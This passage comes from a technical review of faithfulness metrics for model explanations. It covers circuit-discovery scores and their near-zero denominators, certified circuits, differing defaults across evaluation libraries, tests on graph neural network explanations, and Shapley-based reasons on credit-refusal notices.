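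Zero is a perfect match. An empty circuit doesn't react to the prompt at all, so $Q_C$ is 0 and $U$ is 1.

One of the paper's experiments ran a separate circuit search for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, so that no other prompt could influence the result. On prompt 78, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Dividing by a very small $Q_G$ can produce such a score. A gap of 0.08 gives an unfaithfulness of 80 if $Q_G$ is 0.001, whereas a larger gap of 0.1 gives only 0.2 if $Q_G$ is 0.5. Consistent with this explanation, the prompts with the worst scores tended to have the smallest $Q_G$, and their gaps before division tended to be smaller.

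$Q_G$ is the same for every circuit tested on one prompt, so dividing by it can't explain why a larger circuit did worse. The gap itself must have grown about 300-fold. Where the full model hardly reacts, a tiny circuit that also hardly reacts will score well, which may be all that happened with 31 edges. The added edges probably carried signals for and against the right answer that cancel in the full model but not in the larger circuit. To avoid crediting lucky matches, the paper also reports a pessimistic score for each circuit size, which is the worst score among circuits of that size or larger.

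The paper calls this variation between prompts largely benign. That seems right about the most extreme scores, but its analysis also gives a reason not to ignore them. When the model reacts weakly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute about the same. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of what the model is doing, which accounts for part of the bad score.

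### Noise floors

Near-zero denominators can also distort the average for a whole dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the same fraction as the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, with the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one as the denominator. To estimate how much of a difference in faithfulness could easily come from the choice of test prompts, they kept the circuit fixed and drew two bootstrap samples from its 200 test prompts. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores as the noise floor.

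Across 49 variants of four tasks, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. The floor was about 122 points for another variant, from a task in which the model reads which object is in which coloured box and names the contents of one box. On this variant, the fully ablated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did almost as well as the full model, so the denominator of the score was close to zero. The circuit found on this variant scored 0.57 there, and a circuit found on another variant of the task scored 2.49. Rai and colleagues excluded the case because no difference could have exceeded the floor.

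Quadrupling the number of test prompts should roughly halve an ordinary floor, but it would help less in a case like this one, where the score's denominator may be close to zero even with more prompts. The floors also leave out part of the uncertainty, because Rai and colleagues did not search for the circuit again on each sample.

### Whether different circuits are different explanations

Two circuits with little overlap could describe different mechanisms or the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 copying circuits that they extracted from five Pythia models with ACDC. They kept the task the same but drew the tokens to be copied from four bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, and from a fifth, mixed set. They ran ACDC on three fresh batches of prompts for each model and token set.

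The circuits differed a great deal, even between batches from one band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs. But a circuit tested on another batch from its band kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy. Edges that appeared for only one band were nearly as useful on the others. Adding them to the edges common to all five sets raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

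This would not have shown up under the lenient test, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing edges. Lenient scores were furthest above strict ones in Pythia-1.4B, where the edges common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy under the strict test but looked almost complete under the lenient one. Edges found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap under the strict test in every model except the smallest.

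To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. They confirmed in six models that these two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 across batches and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

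Rai and colleagues found real differences between circuits within ordinary tasks. They varied the wording, length or content of the prompts and tested whether the circuit found on one variant was as faithful on another as that variant's own circuit, allowing for the noise floor. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no edges. These results are compatible with the copying study, which changed how common the tokens were but not the form of the prompt.

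Overlap alone would not have separated these cases. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had Jaccard indices of 0.30 to 0.48, about the same as those of interchangeable copying circuits. Rai and colleagues got 0.58 for circuits from two halves of one dataset and 0.026 for two random sets, each containing 5% of the edges.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit describes a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, with only 2% of its edges in neither. Not every mixed circuit scored well on both tasks. With plain edge attribution patching,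 the circuit for the same pair of tasks scored only 0.08 on boxes.

### Guarantees of stability

If small changes to the prompts can alter a circuit, one remedy is to keep only the parts that survive them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with any existing search algorithm. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it. If neither the runs that select it nor the runs that reject it reach that share, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

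The guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or swaps one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the default settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. If someone swaps one example, the 60% of runs that delete it come out the same as before. Only the other 40% can change, so a component that more than 95% of runs selected must still be selected by more than 55%, a majority.

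Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the method's decision about the component stays the same, but the formula doesn't support this. If an algorithm always selects a component unless one particular example is present, adding that example could lower the share of runs that select the component from 100% to 60%. The method would then abstain, even though most runs still select the component.

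In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for indirect objects still needed 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG, and both had perfect accuracy. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, covering up to 59 changes, and reusing calculations keeps the total computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

Dropping unstable components could still damage a circuit when a model has several interchangeable routes. If a search picks each of two routes half the time, the method abstains on both, although the model needs one of them. In the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, for example, the edges present in all five sets recovered little of the accuracy, while those present in most sets recovered nearly all of it. This problem did not arise in the certified GPT-2 circuits, which kept their accuracy.

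A circuit can be stable without being faithful, just as a metric can be reliable without being valid. An algorithm that always returned the same hundred edges would pass certification at any radius. Anani and colleagues therefore measure accuracy as well, but their test for images is weak evidence that a circuit matches the model. They test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits and the model can agree on at most 13% of the images. The circuits may have isolated the features that identify each class, but they do not reproduce the network's behavior on these photographs.

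## Evaluation software and different versions of the same metric

Researchers can write their own code for a metric or use an evaluation library, a package of ready-made metrics. A library saves work and lets different groups run the same code. But it fills in a default for every setting the user doesn't specify, so a score can depend on choices the researchers didn't make. Two libraries can also use the same name for different calculations.

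### What the main libraries include

The Quantus library scores attributions, mostly for image classifiers. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) count 27 metrics in the library, nine of which measure faithfulness. These nine include pixel-flipping, IROF, infidelity and faithfulness correlation. Users can replace almost any part of a metric, including the function that fills in removed pixels.

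*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) supplies datasets, 16 trained models, six explanation methods and a random baseline, all for tabular data. Eight of its 11 metrics measure faithfulness. Six of these compare an attribution with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which serve as ground truth. The other two, PGI and PGU, need no ground truth. Barr and colleagues also used PGI. PGU perturbs the features outside the top $k$, so a small change in the model's prediction is good.

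*Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of the text-model library EvalxNLP, lists metrics for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity, which the developers re-implemented from the original papers. One of them is soft sufficiency, and an exact re-implementation of it would keep its bias towards attributions with large values.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit as combining two circuit search algorithms, EAP and EAP-IG, with evaluation by patching, on a fixed set of tasks for models of about GPT-2's size. The paper introduces a larger library, CircuitKIT, with 13 search algorithms and six diagnostics, including stability across data samples and a comparison with random circuits of the same size.

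Two of CircuitKIT's diagnostics measure faithfulness with nearly the same fraction as the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*. Their zero point is the full model's logit difference on altered prompts. The patching version replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt, while the ablation version replaces them with zeros or means. Seth and colleagues ran both versions on GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, using zeros for ablation.

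| Search algorithm | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG with a different path) | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| IBCircuit (learns which components to keep) | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |

EAP-GP ties for first place under patching but comes fifth under ablation, where CD-T is first. ACDC's poor scores are weak evidence about the algorithm itself, because it selects a variable number of edges and CircuitKIT had to convert them into a fixed number of components. ACDC scored far better in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which kept the edges ACDC selected.

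The CircuitKIT paper also reports different ablation scores for EAP-IG on the same model and task. The score is 0.698 in the table but 0.33 in a demonstration run that set only the algorithm and the level of detail.

### Faithfulness correlation in three versions

Bhatt and colleagues introduced faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of features and correlates each set's total attribution with the drop in the model's output. The table compares their version with the defaults in Quantus's documentation and in the source code of BEExAI, a library for tabular data.

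| Choice | Bhatt and colleagues | Quantus | BEExAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero or the dataset average | Black | Zero |
| Features in each set | 2, 10 or 20 | 224 | Chosen by the user |
| Random sets per input | Not stated | 100 | 20 |
| Rescaling of attributions | To unit length | Division by the maximum | None |
| Absolute values | None | None | Of the output change, for regression only |
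| Model output | Logit | Logit | Output of the supplied model |
| Correlation | One per input | One per input | One for all inputs together |

Some differences between versions don't change the score. Bhatt and colleagues' formula adds up the attributions in a set, while BEExAI's code averages them, but the correlation is the same because every set has the same size. Dividing all of an input's attributions by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation for that input either.

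The replacement value can change how a metric ranks methods. In Bhatt and colleagues' results on hospital records, with sets of 20 features, the plain gradient scored lowest of six methods when the replacement value was zero (0.28) and highest when it was the dataset average (0.63). A user who accepts BEExAI's default of zero would see only the first result.

Quantus's default of 224 features suits one image size. It covers 0.4% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image but 22% of those in a CIFAR-10 image. It also exceeds the number of columns in most tables, although Quantus lists tabular data as a supported type.

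The choice between logits and probabilities can also reverse the ranking of features. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits of 3 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. Removing feature A lowers the predicted class's logit to 2, and removing feature B raises the other class's logit to 2. Feature A matters more if we measure the drop in the predicted class's logit (1 against 0), but feature B matters more if we measure the drop in its probability (0.22 against 0.07).

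BEExAI's single correlation over all inputs can have the largest effect. For example, removing one feature at a time might produce drops of 1, 2 and 3 for one input and 11, 12 and 13 for another.

| Attributions for the two inputs | Average of the two correlations | One correlation over both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0.16 |
| (3, 2, 1) and (13, 12, 11) | −1 | 0.95 |

The second explanation method orders the features backwards on both inputs. It still gets the better pooled score because its numbers are larger for the input where any removal changes the model's output more. A comment in BEExAI's source code keeps an older version of the metric and describes it as "less efficient but more readable". The older version computes a correlation for each input and then averages them, so it can rank these two methods in the opposite order.

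Three other details in the BEExAI code can distort scores:

- For regression, the code takes the absolute value of the output change but leaves the attribution's sign. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), the correct attribution (3, −3, 1) gets −0.19 when sets contain one feature, while (3, 3, 1) gets a perfect 1.
- The code draws features with replacement, so a set can contain the same feature twice. The feature's attribution then counts twice, though the code removes it only once. In a table with ten columns, about 70% of five-feature sets contain a repeat.
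- The code multiplies each removed feature by the replacement value instead of substituting it. This works for zero, the default. But an age of 40 with a replacement value of 38 would become 1,520.

The original paper could also lead to errors, because its formula uses the drop in the output but its description of the experiments mentions the logits of the altered inputs. For a single input, correlating attributions with those logits instead of the drop reverses the sign of the score, which would rank the worst explanation first. Quantus's documentation repeats the wording about logits. The library's code presumably uses the drop, because the documentation treats higher scores as better and the PyPI description refers to the difference in output.

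### Changes between versions of one library

Naming the library doesn't fully identify a metric, because the library's defaults can change between versions. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 of Quantus changed its default rescaling of attributions because the old function treated positive and negative values differently. If a function divides positive values by the largest positive one and negative values by the size of the most negative one, the attribution (4, −0.1, 1) becomes (1, −1, 0.25), which makes the tiny negative value as large in magnitude as the main one. The correlation with drops in model output of 4, −0.1 and 1 then falls from 1 to 0.92, so the change can affect close rankings.

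Later releases corrected how IROF counts image segments and accumulates removals, and fixed errors in blurring and in handling probabilities. Scores computed before these fixes may not be comparable with scores computed after them.

Version 0.6.0 rewrote five faithfulness metrics, including pixel-flipping and faithfulness correlation, to run faster. The developers compared the old and new code using 30 random runs per sample. They checked that metrics without randomness gave nearly identical numbers, and used statistical tests for the others, which showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because at the usual 5% threshold about 5% of tests would show a difference even if the two versions were equivalent, and 30 runs can miss a small difference. The comparison also doesn't cover differences between libraries.

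### Misleading names

MuFidelity is another name for faithfulness correlation and probably comes from Bhatt and colleagues' symbol $\mu_F$. By default, DEEL-AI's *mu fidelity* divides an image into a 9-by-9 grid and sets 20% of it to zero, using 200 random sets. The MuFidelity in OpenXAI Project, which is unrelated to OpenXAI, also uses a grid size of 9 but adds random noise to the image before removing anything. The noise affects the parts that remain too, so the output can change for reasons unrelated to the removed squares, which would lower the score of even a correct attribution.

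Quantus also has two metrics with similar names, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate. Unlike faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate removes features in steps, one at a time by default, and uses Spearman correlation. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups both kinds of metric with infidelity and sensitivity-n in its catalogue, and this grouping is a more useful guide than the names.

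Researchers also use the word "completeness" to mean different things. Shanklin and colleagues note that some use it as a synonym for faithfulness. In work on Integrated Gradients, it usually means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. An attribution can meet that condition and still give most of the credit to the wrong features.

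### A leaderboard affected by implementation choices

OpenXAI publishes a leaderboard for each combination of dataset and model. For a logistic regression on one real dataset, it lists these scores:

| Explanation method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | Top features with the correct sign | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.297 | 0.391 |
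| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.297 | 0.392 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.485 | 0.082 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.395 | 0.193 |

Gradient × Input ranks last when explanations are compared with the coefficients, but PGI and PGU rank it ahead of the plain gradient. Part of this conflict is legitimate, because the coefficients leave out the feature values that Gradient × Input uses.

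SmoothGrad's lead is harder to justify. The first three methods rank the features identically by absolute value and differ only in sign, so a metric that perturbs the features with the largest absolute values should give them nearly the same scores. The most likely explanation is that PGI selects the features with the highest signed values, so a feature with a large negative attribution counts as unimportant. If so, the ranking of methods depends partly on the sign convention each one uses.

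The perfect 1.000 for Integrated Gradients is also surprising. For a logistic regression, the standard method multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline, so it should usually rank features differently than the coefficients do. The score suggests that OpenXAI's version leaves out that multiplication, so readers may be comparing a different method from the one they know by that name.

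The leaderboard also seems to contain a copying error. Gradient × Input has the same eight scores, to three decimal places, on the synthetic data and on another dataset.

### Warnings, invalid scores and checklists

Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* shows the warning that appears when a user sets up faithfulness correlation. The warning lists the replacement value, the size of the feature sets and the number of runs as settings that probably affect the result. Users can turn it off with one argument. The tutorial also shows how to test the metric under different settings.

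CircuitKIT marks a score as invalid if the full model does worse on the normal prompts than on the altered ones, or if its results on the two are almost equal, which makes the denominator close to zero. Scores can still be extreme when the gap between the two results is just above the cut-off.

A similar problem arises in attribution libraries when every feature has the same attribution, because the correlation is then undefined. In this case, the NaiveFaithfulness metric in MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, gives a warning and a score of zero, which can penalise a reasonable explanation. In the three-feature "or" example, the Shapley value gave every feature 0.3, so with single-feature sets it would score 0 under this rule, while occlusion would score 1.

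Leaving out undefined scores is also a problem, because the averages for different explanation methods could then cover different inputs. CircuitKIT avoids this problem because its denominator depends only on the model and the prompts, so the same cases are invalid for every circuit.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks authors to state the assumptions behind an attribution, which the paper groups into five choices:

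- **Value function:** what it means for a feature to be absent
- **Reference:** which input the method compares the real one with
- **Path:** the route along which the method adds up gradients
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as close to the original
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity the method passes back through the network

These choices describe explanation methods, but a metric needs a similar list. For faithfulness correlation, the list should include the replacement value, the size and number of the random sets, any rescaling or absolute values, the model output used, how scores are combined across inputs, and the library version.

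Authors can't report a default they don't know about, so a published configuration file would be more reliable than a checklist alone. CircuitKIT saves the model, task, algorithm and search settings with each circuit, and can run a whole analysis from one file. A configuration file also needs to record the defaults, because a later release of the software may change them.

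## Whether faithfulness is one measurable quantity

Faithfulness metrics would still conflict if every research group ran the same code with the same defaults. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two rationales in opposite orders even in the three-feature "or" model, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

Researchers interpret disagreement among faithfulness metrics in three ways. On the measurement-error view, every metric roughly estimates the same quantity, so better measurement or a combination of metrics should bring agreement. On the different-claims view, "faithful" does not specify what an explanation asserts about the model, and each metric tests a different assertion. On the contested-concept view, people disagree about what faithfulness is, or it is the wrong goal for some models.

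### Metrics that accept wrong explanations

The best evidence for measurement error comes from metrics that fail to measure what they were designed to measure. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and edges, such as molecules. In some of these models, an extractor selects a few nodes as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the label from those nodes alone.

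In one dataset, each graph has many red and blue nodes plus one green and one violet node. The label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. An extractor can count the colours, then pass the green node to the classifier for one label and the violet node for the other. The model is perfectly accurate, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and doesn't affect the label.

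Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of model to do this on four datasets. They counted how many of the explanations each test rejected, allowing each test 50 altered graphs per input. The table gives the range over the three models for two datasets.

| Test | Coloured graphs | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 21–70% |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 70–75% |
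| Swap everything outside it for part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49% | 94–97% |

The first three tests check whether changes outside the explanation can alter the label. Such changes can alter it, because the label depends on the red and blue nodes, so every acceptance by these tests was a mistake. Deleting everything else fails because it leaves only the green node. With no red or blue nodes, the extractor treats the tie like a red majority and picks the green node again.

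The paper's own metric, the extension sufficiency test, tries many graphs that contain the explanation plus some of the original graph, and records the largest change in the output. Trying more graphs raised its rejection rate to about 65%. The test can reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph looks unusual, and it can't detect an explanation that pads the relevant nodes with irrelevant ones.

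Other metrics also fail to penalize padding. An earlier paper, *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a chain of nodes in which only the nearest neighbour can affect the prediction for the first node. Deleting the one relevant edge cuts the first node off, and so does deleting the whole chain, so a metric that deletes the entire explanation gives the same score to a perfect explanation, which contains only that edge, and to one padded with the rest of the chain. Deleting a fixed number of edges instead solves the problem. When explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the corrected score fell from 54 to 34, while an older metric that deletes random edges rose from 18 to 21.

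### One explanation for ten metrics

If all metrics estimate one quantity, a single explanation should come out best on all of them. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, prove that this can happen for ten metrics, including faithfulness correlation, infidelity, Deletion, Insertion and IROF. Their proof assumes an attribution whose totals correlate as well as possible with the changes in the model's output, whichever sets of features a metric removes. Such an attribution must satisfy the following condition for all sets $A$ and $B$, where $\Delta(A)$ is the change in the output when the features in $A$ are removed:

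$$\sum_{i \in A} \phi_i \ge \sum_{i \in B} \phi_i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta(A) \ge \Delta(B)$$

The proof is sound if such an attribution exists, but the "or" model has none. Removing $x_3$ lowers the score by 0.3 and removing $x_2$ does not change it, so $\phi_3$ must be larger than $\phi_2$. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the score by 0.6, while removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ lowers it by only 0.3, so $\phi_2$ must be larger than $\phi_3$. The four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues use also has no such attribution. Removing feature 1 or 2 alone lowers the score more than removing feature 3 or 4 alone, but removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19 points, compared with 14 for 1 and 2.

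The theorem also excludes some disagreements by definition. Guo and colleagues rewrite infidelity as a correlation, so it no longer depends on the attribution's scale. They also assume that every metric removes features in the same way, so the theorem does not cover differences in replacement values, which cause many of the reversals in practice.

Their method trains a neural network to produce attributions. It collects explanations from existing methods, drops near-duplicates, and keeps only those that pass a threshold on all ten metrics. The network first learns to imitate these explanations and then to make its attribution totals correlate with changes in the output. On 12 combinations of model and dataset, it had the best or tied for the best average rank over the ten metrics.

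Those average ranks ran from 1.8 to 4.4, where an explanation that was best on every metric would average 1. The average was 1.8 on two small tabular datasets and 4.4 for a transformer on ImageNet, where 15 methods were compared. The trained network's faithfulness correlation for that transformer was only 0.026, compared with 0.788 on one of the tabular datasets. Perhaps no attribution satisfies the condition for the ImageNet model, or perhaps training failed to find one. The ranks don't show which is true. They also don't show that the new attributions are more accurate, because the same ten metrics were used to select the training data and to evaluate the result.

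### What an explanation is taken to claim

The different-claims view goes back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who call the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They examine text classifiers built like the self-explaining graph models. In these classifiers, a selector highlights some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers generally accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor received nothing else.

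But the selector may have already determined the label and encoded it in its choice of words, as with the punctuation marks that EVAL-X is meant to detect. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this could happen, they trained another network to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one model, against 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the model's decisions, but this doesn't prove that its predictor used them.

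The green node is also a Trojan explanation. It accurately describes what the classifier received but misrepresents why the graph got its label. In the table above, the deletion test rejected few explanations on molecules, but this may not be a mistake, since a classifier that receives only one node will often change its answer when that node is removed. The deletion test disagrees with the tests that rejected nearly everything partly because they check different claims.

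Jacovi and Goldberg respond by adding people's expectations to the definition. An explanation has "aligned" faithfulness if the model behaves as people would infer from it. Their other 2020 paper kept human judgement out of faithfulness evaluation, but the two positions are compatible because people's reading of an explanation determines what it claims, and measurements on the model are used to test whether that claim is true. A weakness of this definition is that two groups of users may read the same highlight differently, which gives it two standards of faithfulness.

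Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, similarly argue that a metric can fairly judge an explanation only if the two have compatible goals. Attributions for a linear model, for example, can have different goals: the plain gradient describes sensitivity, while Gradient × Input describes each feature's share of the output.

Shanklin and colleagues use this to make an argument about the metrics themselves. They rewrite eight metrics in their common form, then sort them into three groups by what each metric assumes an explanation claims.

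| Group | What the explanation claims | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the features it names changes the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The features it names keep the score high, or changes to the others leave the score alone | Sufficiency, Insertion, PGU |

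### Whether exact rebuilding rules out measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these metrics differ because they define different quantities, not because of measurement error. Their evidence is that each rebuilt metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Writing the formulas for two metrics in one notation can show that they compute different quantities, but not whether both are indicators of the same property. A mercury thermometer measures the height of a column of liquid and an infrared thermometer measures radiation, yet both are instruments for measuring temperature. Similarly, comprehensiveness and AOPC could have different formulas and both be rough indicators of one thing.

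Their stronger argument is that accuracy requires a definite claim, and an explanation of this kind doesn't come with one. A rationale could mean either that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. In the "or" model, $\{x_3\}$ does better on the first claim and $\{x_1\}$ on the second. That example has no sampling, noise or unfamiliar input, so more careful measurement could not reconcile the two scores.

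The argument covers conflicts between the groups better than conflicts within one. Suppose two AOPC scores differ because one test fills removed pixels with black and the other with a blur. If the claim is that the model's score would fall were these pixels black, only the black fill tests it. If the claim is that the model used the information in those pixels, both fills are imperfect ways of removing that information, and the difference is measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the replacement value can be either part of the claim or a source of measurement error. This is a large concession because the replacement value affected scores more than any other choice in Blücher and colleagues' comparison.

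### The reasons for refusing credit

If an explanation's claim depends on its purpose, a well-defined purpose should narrow the choice of metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law requires a notice to state the "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give reasons.

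Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons listed in the notice to an applicant when a machine-learning model makes the decision. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. Each is scored by the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. Shapley values divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the $k$ factors with the largest shares.

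Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this ranks them exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation does:

$$\text{Faith}(N) = \underset{D \sim \kappa}{\text{corr}}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\;\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

$N$ is the set of factors in the notice. The procedure draws a random group of factors $D$, gives them the reference profile's values, and records how far the score falls. It then correlates these drops with the share of the notice's factors that were in the group. The distribution $\kappa$ favours very small and very large groups, which makes the result match the Shapley ranking. The choice of reference profile and the choice of how to treat interacting factors both need a justification.

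The reference can change the reasons an applicant receives. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.3 for each year of credit history and rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use. An applicant has two years of history and uses 80% of their credit.

| Reference profile | Share due to short history | Share due to credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 3 years, 40% | 0.3 | 2.0 | Credit use |
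| Strong applicant: 15 years, 30% | 3.9 | 2.5 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting better. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to teach applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation also gives comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

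The legal part of this case is weaker than the rest, because the same passage of the interpretation also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. The rules allow a threshold reference but don't require it, so most of the support comes from the purpose of the notice.

Interactions are harder to settle. In the paper's example, a short history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

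| Factor | Shapley share | Drop if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley shares lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the interacting factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

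Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work, though. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, correcting one would change nothing, and both would drop off the list despite causing the largest penalty. The rules don't specify which of the two rankings to use, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking to use and how to grade and combine the comparisons.

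The fixed length of the notice also needs justification. The interpretation forbids leaving out any principal reason, and a bank that always names two could leave one out when three or four factors matter about equally.

Even a detailed legal setting allows two defensible rankings of the same notices, and a lender could choose whichever is more convenient. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) conclude that banks and others who certify explanations shouldn't be able to withhold the settings they used.

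### Contested standards and trivial explanations

Both views so far assume some agreement about what makes an explanation accurate. One could instead hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses what the explanation identifies, regardless of how removing features changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement but find none among their eight metrics, all of which are based on the model's scores on altered inputs.

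Their scheme could hardly have found any, because it admits only metrics that judge explanations this way. They reasonably limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. For other kinds of explanation, the standard itself is disputed. Parcalabescu and Frank, for instance, deny that tests of a language model's inputs and outputs measure faithfulness at all, because such tests don't reach the process inside the model.

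Azzolin and colleagues accept the standard but question whether anyone should aim for it. They call an explanation of a graph network strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They consider injective networks, which always keep distinct inputs distinct. When such a network classifies a whole graph, every edge has some effect on the output, however small, so the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph. When it classifies a single node, the explanation is everything within reach of that node. Neither explanation depends on what the network has learned, so both are useless.

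The proof is a bigger problem for strict faithfulness than for faithfulness in general. A linear model with no zero weights has the same problem, since every feature with a nonzero value matters a little, and nobody concludes that such a model can't be explained. The result also doesn't apply to self-explaining networks, where a small, strictly faithful explanation is possible in principle. Azzolin and colleagues note that researchers can settle for explanations that are smaller and faithful enough. But someone must then decide how much unexplained behaviour is acceptable, because the general requirement of faithfulness doesn't include a threshold.

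The same paper proves that two metrics built from one template can differ as much as their scale allows if they permit different changes to the graph. Its experiments found smaller differences. In one comparison of three models, a new set of permitted changes moved one model from second to first, but the scores were 83 and 88 with standard deviations of 6, so chance could explain the swap.

### What the correlations should look like

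The three views lead to different expectations about how metrics correlate.

| View | Within a group | Between groups | With better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Positive, but limited by noise | Also positive, apart from errors that a group shares | All correlations rise towards 1 |
| Different claims | High | Lower, by an amount that depends on the model | Groups stay apart |
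| Contested concept | High if the metrics share a standard | Weak between tests of behaviour and tests of internals | No agreement across standards |

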